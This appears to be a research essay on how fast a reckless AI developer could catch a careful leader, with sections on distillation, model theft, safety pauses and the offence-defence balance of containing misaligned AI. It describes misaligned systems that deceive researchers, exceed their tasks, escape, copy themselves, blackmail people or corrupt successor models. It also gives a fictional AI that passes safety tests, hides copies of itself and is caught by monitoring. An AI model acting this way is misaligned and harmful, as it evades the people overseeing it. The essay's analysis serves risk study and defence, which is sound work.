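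The estimate has several weaknesses. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the drop to 1.4 could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Outsiders also can't check the main argument. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and quotes the company's explanation that this information "could accelerate other AI developers".

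METR's finding says little about whether a follower could catch up, mainly because METR studied a leader. If Anthropic works at twice its former pace for a year while a rival six months behind stays at the former pace, the rival ends up 18 months of work behind. If anything, this is mildly reassuring about a follower that doesn't automate its research. But the finding provides no estimate for a follower that automates more aggressively than Anthropic. And if Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is right, its rivals could speed up by learning how Anthropic works.

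The assessment also shows how hard it is to know a developer's speed. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a developer and its outside evaluators can disagree about this even with access to internal data, a careful developer will find it much harder to judge a secretive rival's speed.

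### How much faster could a reckless developer go?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate to infer how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works for METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

She reasons that capability grows through both better software and more training computation, so if better software alone has doubled the overall pace, software must be improving two and a half to three times as fast as before. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

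Better software in turn needs both researchers' work and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important and that software progresses at a speed proportional to the square root of their product. With the same chips, doubling the speed takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, she raises her estimate for tripling to about ten times. She compares this to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is consistent with her estimate, although people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

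Cotra's model can give a rough idea of how much a developer might gain by being reckless. Suppose two developers have the same chips and get about three-quarters of their current progress from software, a share based on Cotra's numbers. The reckless one gets twice as much research work out of its AI because nobody stops to check it. Its software then improves 1.4 times as fast and its overall capability about 1.3 times as fast, so it needs about 19 months to close a six-month lead. To close that lead in less than four months, it would need ten times as much research work as the careful developer gets. These figures leave out the diminishing returns that Cotra adds at the end, which would make catching up slower.

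On these assumptions, removing the checks does not suddenly reverse the lead unless they were slowing the careful developer down enormously. But the two developers might not have the same chips, and the square-root rule might be wrong.

### Whether a shortage of chips would stop an explosion

Under Cotra's rule, research work and chips can partly replace each other, so a developer short of chips can compensate with much more research work. Some researchers doubt this. Cunningham and colleagues cite papers by Whitfill and Wu (2025) and by Ho and Whitfill (2025) on the possibility that research work and experiments are strong complements, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other. In the extreme case, a laboratory that can run 100 large experiments a year would learn no more with a million brilliant researchers than with a thousand.

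Cunningham and colleagues list other possible bottlenecks besides experiments: the chips that run the AI researchers, the chips that train new models, good data, and human work. They cite a 2024 paper in which Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the data they have, so data should not become a limit. They also note that algorithmic progress has always happened alongside rapid growth in computing power, so there is little evidence of how it would go without that growth.

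If experiments were a strict bottleneck on AI progress, a follower with fewer chips would be easier to contain, because it would stay behind in experiments whatever ideas its AI had. A bottleneck that affected both sides equally would also slow the leader, but it would rule out the sudden acceleration that makes a reckless developer most dangerous.

A laboratory can make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing them better. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure how well AI does this. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting data for training a language model. In each run, the AI model being tested chooses the experiments and draws conclusions from them, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code. The run ends after 40 hours of work on a single H100 chip or 120 hours in total. They also recruited 24 human experts to do the same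 tasks under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is two. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

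If this rate of improvement applied to large-scale research, it would make the bottleneck argument much weaker, because doubling the multiplier has the same effect as doubling the time on the same chips. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked at other ways to reduce the number of experiments needed. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, which raised its efficiency by an estimated 38 per cent and its cost by 53 per cent, though the margin of error includes no improvement in efficiency. They also tested how well models predict the results of experiments without running them. The models have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and if the trend continues, they will have closed 90 per cent of it by October 2030.

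There are good reasons not to read too much into the three-month doubling. It is based on how quickly the models reached the experts' scores, whereas their final scores doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. The tasks had quick, reliable scoring, which real research often lacks. With the scoring method hidden in four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The tests also did not cover choosing which problems to work on. On the other hand, an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human, so a developer willing to spend as much on AI as on an expert could probably get better results.

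Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 submissions by originality, and none contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. They found none in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs either. This suggests that today's models are unlikely to find the kind of method that would let a follower leap ahead, but the evidence is fairly weak because the human experts didn't invent anything either. Doing well on these tasks may not require a new idea, or 40 hours of computing may be too little to find one.

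The tests used a single chip, so they are closer to the work of a group with little computing power than to that of a leading company. Anyone can also rent Opus 5.5, so a reckless developer who is behind can get the same research judgement as its other users. This helps the developer, but it doesn't close the gap to a leader who uses the same model or a better one.

### What the new evidence does to forecasts

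Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into two models of AI progress. The first is the AI Futures Model, by Kokotajlo and colleagues. In this model, the speed of takeoff after AI fully automates coding depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves. Research taste is the ability to choose good problems and experiments and to interpret the results. If it improves quickly enough, each doubling of AI's contribution to research comes faster than the last, even without other improvements. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this a taste-only singularity.

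Under Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, taste doubled about every eight points on Epoch's index, and 51 per cent of 10,000 simulations produced a taste-only singularity. *TasteVal* suggests a doubling every 4.6 points, which raises the figure to 88 per cent and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI Futures Project updated its timelines in November in response to METR's report, so the August settings are no longer its latest view.

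The second model, by Cunningham and colleagues, originally left out research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn add it and find that acceleration would sustain itself if the return to better researchers is above about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues put this return between 0.15 and 0.3, so most of their range is above the new threshold. But this assumes that AI directs all the research. If a third of research spending still goes to people, acceleration sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending.

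Jaffe and Sherburn call both results naive extrapolations, and the results depend mostly on the assumption that eight small tasks represent frontier research. Still, the condition about people matters for containment. If it is roughly right, a careful developer that keeps people in a third of its research might stay just below the threshold at which progress accelerates by itself, while a reckless developer that removes them crosses it. A modest difference in caution could then produce a large difference in speed. Cotra's simpler calculation gives no such threshold, so the two approaches imply different levels of danger from a fast follower, and there is not yet enough data to choose between them.

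### A secret project with half a million chips

In the cases so far, the follower has had about as many chips as the leader. A small secret project would have far fewer, but it might still catch up if everyone else had agreed to slow down. The AI Futures Project considered this case in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

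In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips. At the start of 2029, the world has about 200 million, and about half of them do AI research and development. The secret project would have about 0.25% of the world's chips, or one for every 200 that do AI research openly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which some of the same people wrote, projected 100 million chips by December 2027 and growth by a factor of 2.25 a year, which would give a similar world total of about 225 million by December 2028.

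Half a million chips is still about six times as many as Huawei has at Horinger. Running at 30 per cent of their peak speed, they would take less than six weeks to do the computation that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. The project could therefore reproduce a leading system of 2025 without much trouble, but it would find it much harder to run the thousands of experiments needed to get beyond the best legal systems.

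This is the main reason the scenario predicts slow progress for such a project. It treats computing power as a key driver of progress. The agreement is also meant to leave little for the project to copy. Legal developers improve their systems mostly by using more chips, so fewer new algorithms can leak. The project would find it hard to use the best legal AI systems for its research, because monitors would look for this, and it would find it hard to stay hidden for years. The scenario gives the project around a 10 per cent chance of reaching AI better than the top human experts before 2040 without anybody noticing. It gives about a 50 per cent chance that the agreement itself collapses or seriously weakens by then.

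Cotra's rule gives a rough estimate of how slowly the project's software might improve. If the project had as much research work as the legal developers but only one two-hundredth of their chips for experiments, its software would improve about 14 times more slowly than theirs. If its researchers were also AI systems running on those chips, it would have one two-hundredth of the research work too, and its software would improve 200 times more slowly. It would do somewhat better than this at first, because ideas that the leaders have already found are easier to find again.

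A slow project can still catch up with leaders that are moving even more slowly. Suppose the legal developers are ahead by two years of progress at the pace before the agreement, and now move at a tenth of that pace. A secret project moving at a fifth of the old pace closes the gap by a tenth of a month of progress each month. It reaches the leaders' present level in ten years and catches up with them in 20. If it finds a method that lets it move at the full old pace, it reaches their present level in two years and catches up less than three months later.

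Several readers of the scenario worried about this kind of discovery. One argued that if researchers can keep publishing freely, they will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. The same reader quoted Byrnes as having a similar concern, and wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research, as the United States has restricted military radar technology since the Second World War.

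The size of the discovery needed depends on what the project is trying to do. To make up for a 200-fold disadvantage in chips, it would need software 200 times as efficient as its rivals'. A gain that large would take between five and six years at the rate that training a system like GPT-2 has become more efficient. A smaller discovery could be enough if the project only needs to reach a dangerous level that the leaders passed some time ago.

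Another reader thought that around 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would make such a discovery unlikely without a great many chips. The scenario's defenders added that sudden leaps from new designs seem to be rare among developers with much less computing power than the leaders. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that they are hard to find, though advances in neuroscience might make this easier. This argument from past experience is reasonable, but it would be less convincing if millions of capable AI systems were looking for new methods.

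A third reader objected that an efficient learning method would still be limited by the size of the model it could run, then withdrew the objection. In the scenario, chips keep accumulating while the agreement deliberately slows algorithmic progress, so a breakthrough would have a larger effect than in a world where algorithms had kept improving and chips were scarce.

Keeping research secret would ease some of these problems and worsen others. If the new method is public, every reckless developer can use it, but so can the leaders, and once they do, their advantage in chips is as large as before. If only the secret project knows the method, the leaders may not learn that they have lost their lead until it is too late. Kokotajlo replied to the first critic that restrictions on researchers would probably also make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and the arguments that a system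 is safe. Another participant asked what would keep the agreement stable if the American and Chinese governments both knew of an extremely efficient method, since each could then run superintelligent systems without the other knowing.

Even publishing a new method would not immediately restore the two sides' earlier relative positions. A reckless developer can use the method the day it appears, while a careful developer must first find out whether systems built with it are aligned, and some of its earlier safety work may not apply to them.

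## How safety work and copying use up a lead

A developer that is twelve months ahead and spends four months making its system safe has eight months left. If its rival also copies enough of its work to arrive three months early, the lead falls to five. In the earlier example, the defence takes nine months to build and the attack takes two to prepare, so the developer needs a lead of seven months. Eight is just enough, while five leaves the defence two months late. The leads that researchers measure, such as the three or four months between closed and open-weight models, do not subtract the time a careful developer would spend on safety work.

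### How much time different plans assume

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) groups plans for making powerful AI safe by how much political support each would need. More support brings a longer lead. The last column of the table subtracts a four-month safety delay, which comes from the earlier example, not from Greenblatt.

| Plan | Who backs the safety work | Lead | Left after four months of safety work |
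|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | More than 9 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 8 to 32 months |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | 5 months at most |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | None |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under a fifth plan, E. Under Plan E, hardly anybody works on the problem and the main task is to win political support. The lead can't explain all of this difference. A world whose governments agree to spend ten years on safety would probably also have stricter laws and fewer reckless developers. A company that was ten years ahead in today's world would not have all those advantages.

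Greenblatt considers how likely and how dangerous each plan is, and concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D and that the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. Those plans leave very little time for containment. Even the longest lead in Plan C, nine months, is two months too short in the earlier example.

### Spending most of the lead on a pause

In 2026 Greenblatt and a co-author worked out Plan C in more detail, in a draft alignment roadmap that accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. They imagine a responsible company that is between one and twelve months ahead and whose leaders will make large sacrifices for safety, such as slowing down for several months. The company improves its AI until the AI can take over both AI research and safety research. It then stops adding capability and uses most of its lead to make the system trustworthy enough for that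 work. If this succeeds, the AI takes charge of building its successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions.

The main reason for stopping so late is that better AI speeds up safety work. In one estimate, Greenblatt assumes that if AI multiplies the labour going into AI research by some factor, it multiplies safety labour by that factor to the power of 0.6. Greenblatt expects safety research to speed up less than other AI research because people understand it less well and find its results harder to check. When AI research labour has tripled, safety labour has grown to 1.9 times its old level, and when AI research labour has grown fifteenfold, safety labour has grown about fivefold. If making a system safe would take a year at the old pace and depends only on labour, it takes a little over six months for a company that stops at the threefold point and less than two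 and a half months for one that stops at the fifteenfold point.

A company that stops late has to run more dangerous systems before it can trust them. Greenblatt and his co-author would accept some of that risk to have more time at the end. A company with a very large lead could stop earlier and still have enough time left.

Poor security can also be a reason to slow down early. If China's progress depends mostly on leaked American models and algorithms, American companies that slow down together will slow China too, so they will lose almost none of their lead. Greenblatt and his co-author suggest that the Americans could then slow to the pace China would manage by itself. This fits Gan's model, in which a follower that mostly copies needs twice as long to catch up once the leader stops.

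The company can't spend its whole lead on the pause, because its AI will need some of that lead afterwards. An AI that builds the next generation of systems has to check that they are aligned too. If a reckless rival has caught up by then, the AI must either skip some checks or fall behind.

Greenblatt and his co-author write that even under this plan, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome, because a company with so short a lead can't do enough safety work. They also expect real companies to behave less sensibly than the one in the plan, and to keep adding capability after they should have stopped.

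The plan also puts less priority on protecting the world against cyberattacks and pathogens than plans with longer leads do, because the company will soon hand over to a far more capable AI anyway. Much of the work of containment would therefore begin only after the pause, with whatever lead remained. But the company can try to extend its lead by having its AI develop ways to verify international agreements or gather evidence that would persuade governments to slow its rivals down.

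### When aligned systems stay slower or more expensive

A pause shortens the lead by a fixed number of months. If aligned systems also take longer to build than misaligned ones, the lead keeps shrinking after the pause ends. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra time and money that aligned systems require.

Suppose that when the pause ends, the reckless developer still needs two months to reach the careful developer's level. If both then progress at the same speed, the gap stays at two months. If safety checks make every improvement take the careful developer 10 per cent longer, the reckless developer catches up after 22 months. If they make every improvement take 50 per cent longer, it catches up after six months, and if they double the time, after four. A two-month lead could therefore be plenty if safety checks add little time, but if they add a lot, the defenders would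 have to finish very quickly.

An aligned system might instead need more computing power to run. If it needs twice as much to do the same work, its developer can run only half as many copies. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, the developer needs about 3.6 months of progress to make up the difference. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the developer needs 11 days.

A pause sets a developer back further when progress is faster. Four months of progress multiplies effective compute by about 2.2 at the slower rate and by more than 2,000 at the faster one. In a fast takeoff, a careful developer should therefore choose safety methods that use many more chips over ones that take a few more weeks.

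### Four ways to end the race

A developer that keeps diverting resources to safety work will eventually lose its lead unless the race ends. Greenblatt and his co-author describe four ways the leading company, or its AI, could prevent anyone from building a misaligned superintelligence.

The company could solve alignment and give the solution to its competitors. If the solution takes little extra effort to use, they will probably adopt it, and the world will have many aligned AIs. The lead then only has to last until every competitor has adopted the solution. But as Karnofsky warned, a single developer that refused to make even 10 per cent more effort could cause a catastrophe.

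If the method for keeping AI under control takes a lot of extra time and resources, competitors that are racing hard won't use it, and their systems will probably escape their control. The leader could try to outpace them all, first in software and then in physical technology. This is hardest when the method adds the most work, because the leader has to do that work while staying ahead.

Governments could also pass a law that lets only the leading company build such systems, or one that makes every developer use the expensive solution. Under the second law, the tax would no longer put the careful developer at a disadvantage, because it would apply to its rivals too. Either law would have to take effect before a reckless developer finished its system, and a law in one country wouldn't bind developers in another.

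The fourth way is sabotage. The leader could hack its competitors, make their AI systems secretly loyal to itself, or, in the extreme case, take over the world. Sabotage would not require a government's permission or a rival's cooperation, so it may be tempting when only weeks are left. It would also be extremely dangerous, because if the leader was wrong about its own system being aligned, it would be helping a misaligned AI take power.

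### Copying ideas and hiring people

A rival can shorten the lead by copying, even if the careful developer never pauses. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might keep up with them. Such a company can learn from published research, from gossip, and by hiring the leaders' former employees. Even just hearing that something works helps rivals decide where to put their effort. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less training computation.

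Copying an idea still takes time. Even a company that understood a new method on the day it appeared might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has evidently not replaced their own research.

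Ideas and people also move from followers to leaders, because leaders read their followers' papers and can usually pay more. According to Epoch AI, researchers early in their careers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch therefore doubts that copied ideas could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. It also notes that copying mainly helps a company catch up, while overtaking requires new ideas. This is only partly reassuring for containment, since a reckless developer's system can become dangerous without overtaking anyone else's.

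The plan in *AI 2040* would deliberately make research easier to copy. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China would publish the architectures, training methods and alignment techniques used in their main training centres, which should speed up safety research. This makes sense if an agreement already prevents everybody from racing ahead, but a careful developer that published all this without one would give away much of its lead.

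### The dispute over distillation

Distillation now usually means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. This example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

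In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and that the companies used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around American restrictions. They also said that distillation had made development significantly faster and cheaper.

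China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had admitted distilling many Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. In Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress partly to self-reliance, though she said she had not read the specific reports.

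The ministry's claim that borrowing goes both ways has some support. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. But building on a model that its owner has published is different from using fake accounts to collect a model's answers against the owner's terms.

Sources disagree about how much of China's catching up comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and the American and Chinese governments both have a stake in the answer.

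Nathan Lambert, who works on the open model Olmo, examined Anthropic's figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He considers DeepSeek's share, about 150,000 exchanges, negligible. Moonshot had 3.4 million and MiniMax 13 million, which he estimates came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, or fragments of text, in total. One of the data sets used to train Olmo 3 had only 20 billion. The Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges could meaningfully improve a model, but Lambert wouldn't call them crucial, and he doubts anybody could easily measure their effect in months. One reason is that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's answers.

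*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by someone at the AI company Zyphra, similarly argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big improvements come from reinforcement learning. Zyphra distils other companies' models itself because this is much cheaper than paying human experts. China has plenty of experts who could write the same material, so an effective ban on distillation would probably make Chinese models more expensive without stopping their progress.

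Epoch AI thinks distillation is more important than copied ideas. Its weak guess, from patchy evidence, is that a company with little computing power can get close to the leaders' general abilities with several times less computation, but probably not ten times less. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a threefold reduction equals almost six months of progress and a fivefold reduction more than eight. Both are longer than the measured gap between open-weight and closed models. These conversions probably exaggerate the effect on the lead, because the leading companies distil their own models and get some of the same benefit. The agencies' word "core" looks too strong, given how much reinforcement learning the followers still have to do. But distillation may save followers a few months, which is a large part of a lead of only three or four months.

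The savings can be much larger for a single skill. When smaller models learned from DeepSeek's R1, the saving in training computation was several-fold on a test of graduate-level science but more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. A reckless developer might therefore close the gap in one dangerous skill while staying well behind overall.

Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a careful developer can prevent it by keeping its best system private. Fewer defenders could then use the system, and the developer would lose the income from selling it. Anthropic compromised by giving Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. For models on general sale, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to prevent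 distillation completely while companies sell access to their models, and he doubts that any leading company will stop selling access.

A pause could make distillation much less useful to a rival. If the leader releases nothing new, its rivals can learn only from models they have already had time to copy. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who relied too much on distillation would depend on breakthroughs by more advanced companies. A careful leader that pauses loses less of its lead if its rivals depend on its breakthroughs in this way.

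### Stolen models

Theft can end a lead in one day. A rival that steals the weights of the leader's model reaches the leader's level as soon as it has enough chips to run the model, even if it was a year behind. Stolen algorithms take longer to help because the thief still has to train a model, but they can improve every model it trains afterwards.

The leader is particularly vulnerable during a long pause for safety work, because it has a very capable system that isn't yet safe. If the risk of theft is 3 per cent a month, a seven-month pause carries about a 19 per cent chance of losing the lead altogether. A system stolen at the start of the pause would also be misaligned, because the leader would not have had time to fix it. Greenblatt and his co-author consider model weights the most important thing for a company to secure.

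A misaligned AI inside the leading company could also escape, or pass research secrets to another project. Greenblatt and his co-author think this is less likely to lead directly to catastrophe than an AI that stays and secretly corrupts the company's next models. An escaped AI would have to find a great many chips elsewhere, while the leading company already has them.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic have weighed delay

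On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company shelved the model because it fell short of its safety standard. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites reports that in internal tests the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

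This shows that a leading company with close rivals will sometimes accept a delay. But this delay was fairly easy to accept. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so it already had new products to sell. Customers also don't want a model that lies to them and uses their apps without permission. Developers would find it harder to hold back a model that behaved well in every test but that they had other reasons to distrust, which is the situation Karnofsky worries about.

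Cancelling a release also uses up less of a lead than stopping development. The company keeps the model and everything it learned from building it, and its rivals can't distil a model they can't use. OpenAI also stopped some development in the September training pause, which its leaders said had hurt its competitive position.

When Anthropic dropped its apparent promise to pause alone, in February 2026, it argued that less careful rivals would set the pace during such a pause. This argument is strong against pauses longer than the company's lead but much weaker against shorter ones. A company three months ahead can stop for two months and restart a month ahead. But according to Epoch AI's scores, the best models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had on sale in spring 2026 were only about six weeks apart. If the leader of that group stopped for four months, it would restart about two and a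 half months behind. The effect on containment depends on who overtakes it. If the new leader is also careful, the world may still have an aligned system before the reckless developer has a misaligned one.

Greenblatt and his co-author seriously consider whether a responsible leader should stop adding capability and let others overtake it. It could then put all its resources into safety research and give the results to whichever company ended up in front. Giving up its lead would also show governments and competitors that it believed the danger was serious. They think company leaders are very unlikely to agree to this. They also admit that competitors might not use the research properly, but warn that this objection may be self-serving when it comes from a company that wants to stay ahead.

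## How much stronger the defenders must be

Even a defence that is ready in time can be too weak. How strong it must be depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how easy attacking is compared with defending. If the careful developer's system is only as capable as the misaligned one, it may overlook a weakness that the attacker finds. But weaker defenders can also win if the attacker has to come through a few places that they guard well.

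### When extra effort helps the attacker and when it helps the defender

Military scholars often describe the balance between attack and defence as a ratio of costs. If a country must spend $3 million to defeat one that has spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3:1. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that this assumes the same ratio at every scale, so that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million. The paper argues that the ratio often changes as both sides invest more, with extra investment tending to help the attacker at first and the defender later.

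Suppose an army has to hold ten river crossings. To break through at a crossing, an attacker needs three times as many soldiers as the defenders have there, but each crossing has room for only 25 attackers. If both sides have 50 soldiers, the defenders can put five at each crossing, and the attacker can break through with 15. If both sides have 100, the defenders can put ten at each crossing, so the attacker needs 30 but can fit only 25. The defenders would then hold even against 1,000 soldiers, as long as the attacker attacked only once.

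Software flaws follow a similar pattern. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers and defenders search the same program for flaws. The defenders fix each flaw they find, so the attacker benefits only from those they have missed. On average, the number of flaws the attacker can use is

flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws that the defenders miss

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws.

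| Flaws the attacker finds | Usable flaws if the defenders find equally many | Flaws the defenders must find to leave one usable flaw on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50 (25 times as many as the attacker) |
| 10 | 9 | 90 (9 times as many) |
| 50 | 25 | 98 (about twice as many) |
| 90 | 9 | 99 (1.1 times as many) |
| 100 | 0 | 99 (slightly fewer) |

The defenders have to be many times better than the attacker when both sides search badly, but only equally good when both can find nearly everything. If a single flaw can cause a catastrophe, an average of one flaw in the attacker's hands is still too many, because in every row of the table the attacker would then usually have at least one. The defenders are safe only once they have found practically all the flaws, and after that the attacker's strength no longer matters.

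Better AI might therefore make software less safe for a while and much safer later. Nobody knows how many flaws the world's software still contains, so it is unclear which row of the table applies. Defenders found 10,000 vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, but these could be a small or large share of the total.

In the model, the two sides find flaws independently and nobody adds new ones. But if both sides use similar AI systems, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defenders. New code helps the attacker by adding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run if they can find most of the flaws faster than programmers introduce them.

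Some kinds of defence never reach the point where more investment by both sides helps the defender. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of hitting. On average, two of eight missiles get past 16 interceptors, and 200 of 800 get past 1,600. The ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might form something like a wall, since they can hover and coordinate, but they are far from certain, and they did not analyse pathogens.

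### Where attackers have the advantage

*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the same AI system can favour attackers in one area and defenders in another. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, by authors from the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, tries to rate each area separately.

| Area | Present balance | What AI could add to attack | What AI could add to defence |
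|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours attack | Quick design of new pathogens | Faster detection and countermeasures |
| Computer security | Moderately favours attack | Finding and exploiting flaws, self-copying | Automatic repair, proofs that code is correct |
| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps favours attack | Propaganda in huge quantities | Automatic fact-checking |
| Persuading individuals | Unclear | Arguments tailored to one person's weaknesses | AI advisers that detect manipulation |
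| Physical attack | Depends on the situation | Better drones, new weapons | Surveillance, stronger infrastructure, lasers |
| Gaining economic power | Uncertain | Legal and illegal ways to make money | Aligned AI that takes the opportunities first |

The ratings are the authors' judgements, which they call speculative. The ratings are most useful for showing that a single figure for the required lead could be badly wrong. A careful developer whose system is twice as good as the attacker's at everything might be safe from cyberattacks but in serious danger from a pathogen.

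### Defenders who must obey the law

According to the Existential Risk Observatory's analysis, the defenders would also be at a disadvantage even if their systems were as capable as the misaligned one, because aligned systems have to stay within the law. People and companies own those systems and are responsible for what they do. A misaligned system can steal money, break into computers to run copies of itself, and blackmail people into helping it.

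How much a defensive AI may do depends on who runs it. A private security company can protect its clients' computers, but it generally can't break into other people's computers to delete a hostile AI. The police can do more, but only after somebody has broken a law, and only in their own country. An army can act abroad, but this might start a war. A security service can act secretly, but it runs the same risk if another country finds out. An AI that advised a head of government could help with anything the constitution allows, though aligning it would be especially important.

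These limits seem fairly serious for defences that involve attacking the misaligned system, but much less serious for the rest, since nobody needs a warrant to repair their own software or stockpile masks. If the reckless developer realises that it has lost control of its system, it may ask for help, which would remove most of the legal difficulty. The difficulty remains if the developer thinks its system is harmless or wants it to take over.

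Obeying the law also helps defenders, because they can openly hire people, buy chips, warn the public and ask governments for help. A misaligned system that has to hide can do much less of this. Governments could also give defenders emergency powers, but passing the necessary laws takes time, and the powers could be dangerous.

### The single-route argument

People often compare layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese, because a threat that gets through a hole in one slice will probably hit the next. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks this is the best approach available, but warns that if an attacker can win in just one area, and winning there is enough to take over the world, the whole defence fails however good it is elsewhere. It calls this the single domain theorem.

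As worded, the theorem is true almost by definition. How much stronger the defenders must be depends on how many routes of attack exist and how hard each one is to block. Suppose there are five routes, the defenders have a 90 per cent chance of blocking each, and the attacker can try them all. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a 41 per cent chance of getting through at least one. To reduce that to 10 per cent, the defenders would need about a 98 per cent chance of blocking each route.

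But a single route usually has several steps, and the defenders can stop the attacker at any of them. A system trying to release a pathogen may need money, laboratory equipment and human helpers, and it has to avoid detection throughout. If the defenders have only an even chance of stopping it at each of these four steps, it succeeds about 6 per cent of the time. A failed attempt may also expose it, so it probably can't try every route in turn.

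*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives a fictional example of layered defenses. A logistics AI passes its safety tests, hides copies of itself in its partners' systems and starts taking control of warehouse equipment. Network monitoring picks up unusual traffic, and separate monitoring of AI systems detects how much computing power it is using. People disconnect it before it can do much harm. The example shows how layers could work, but the attacker's carelessness makes it easier to catch.

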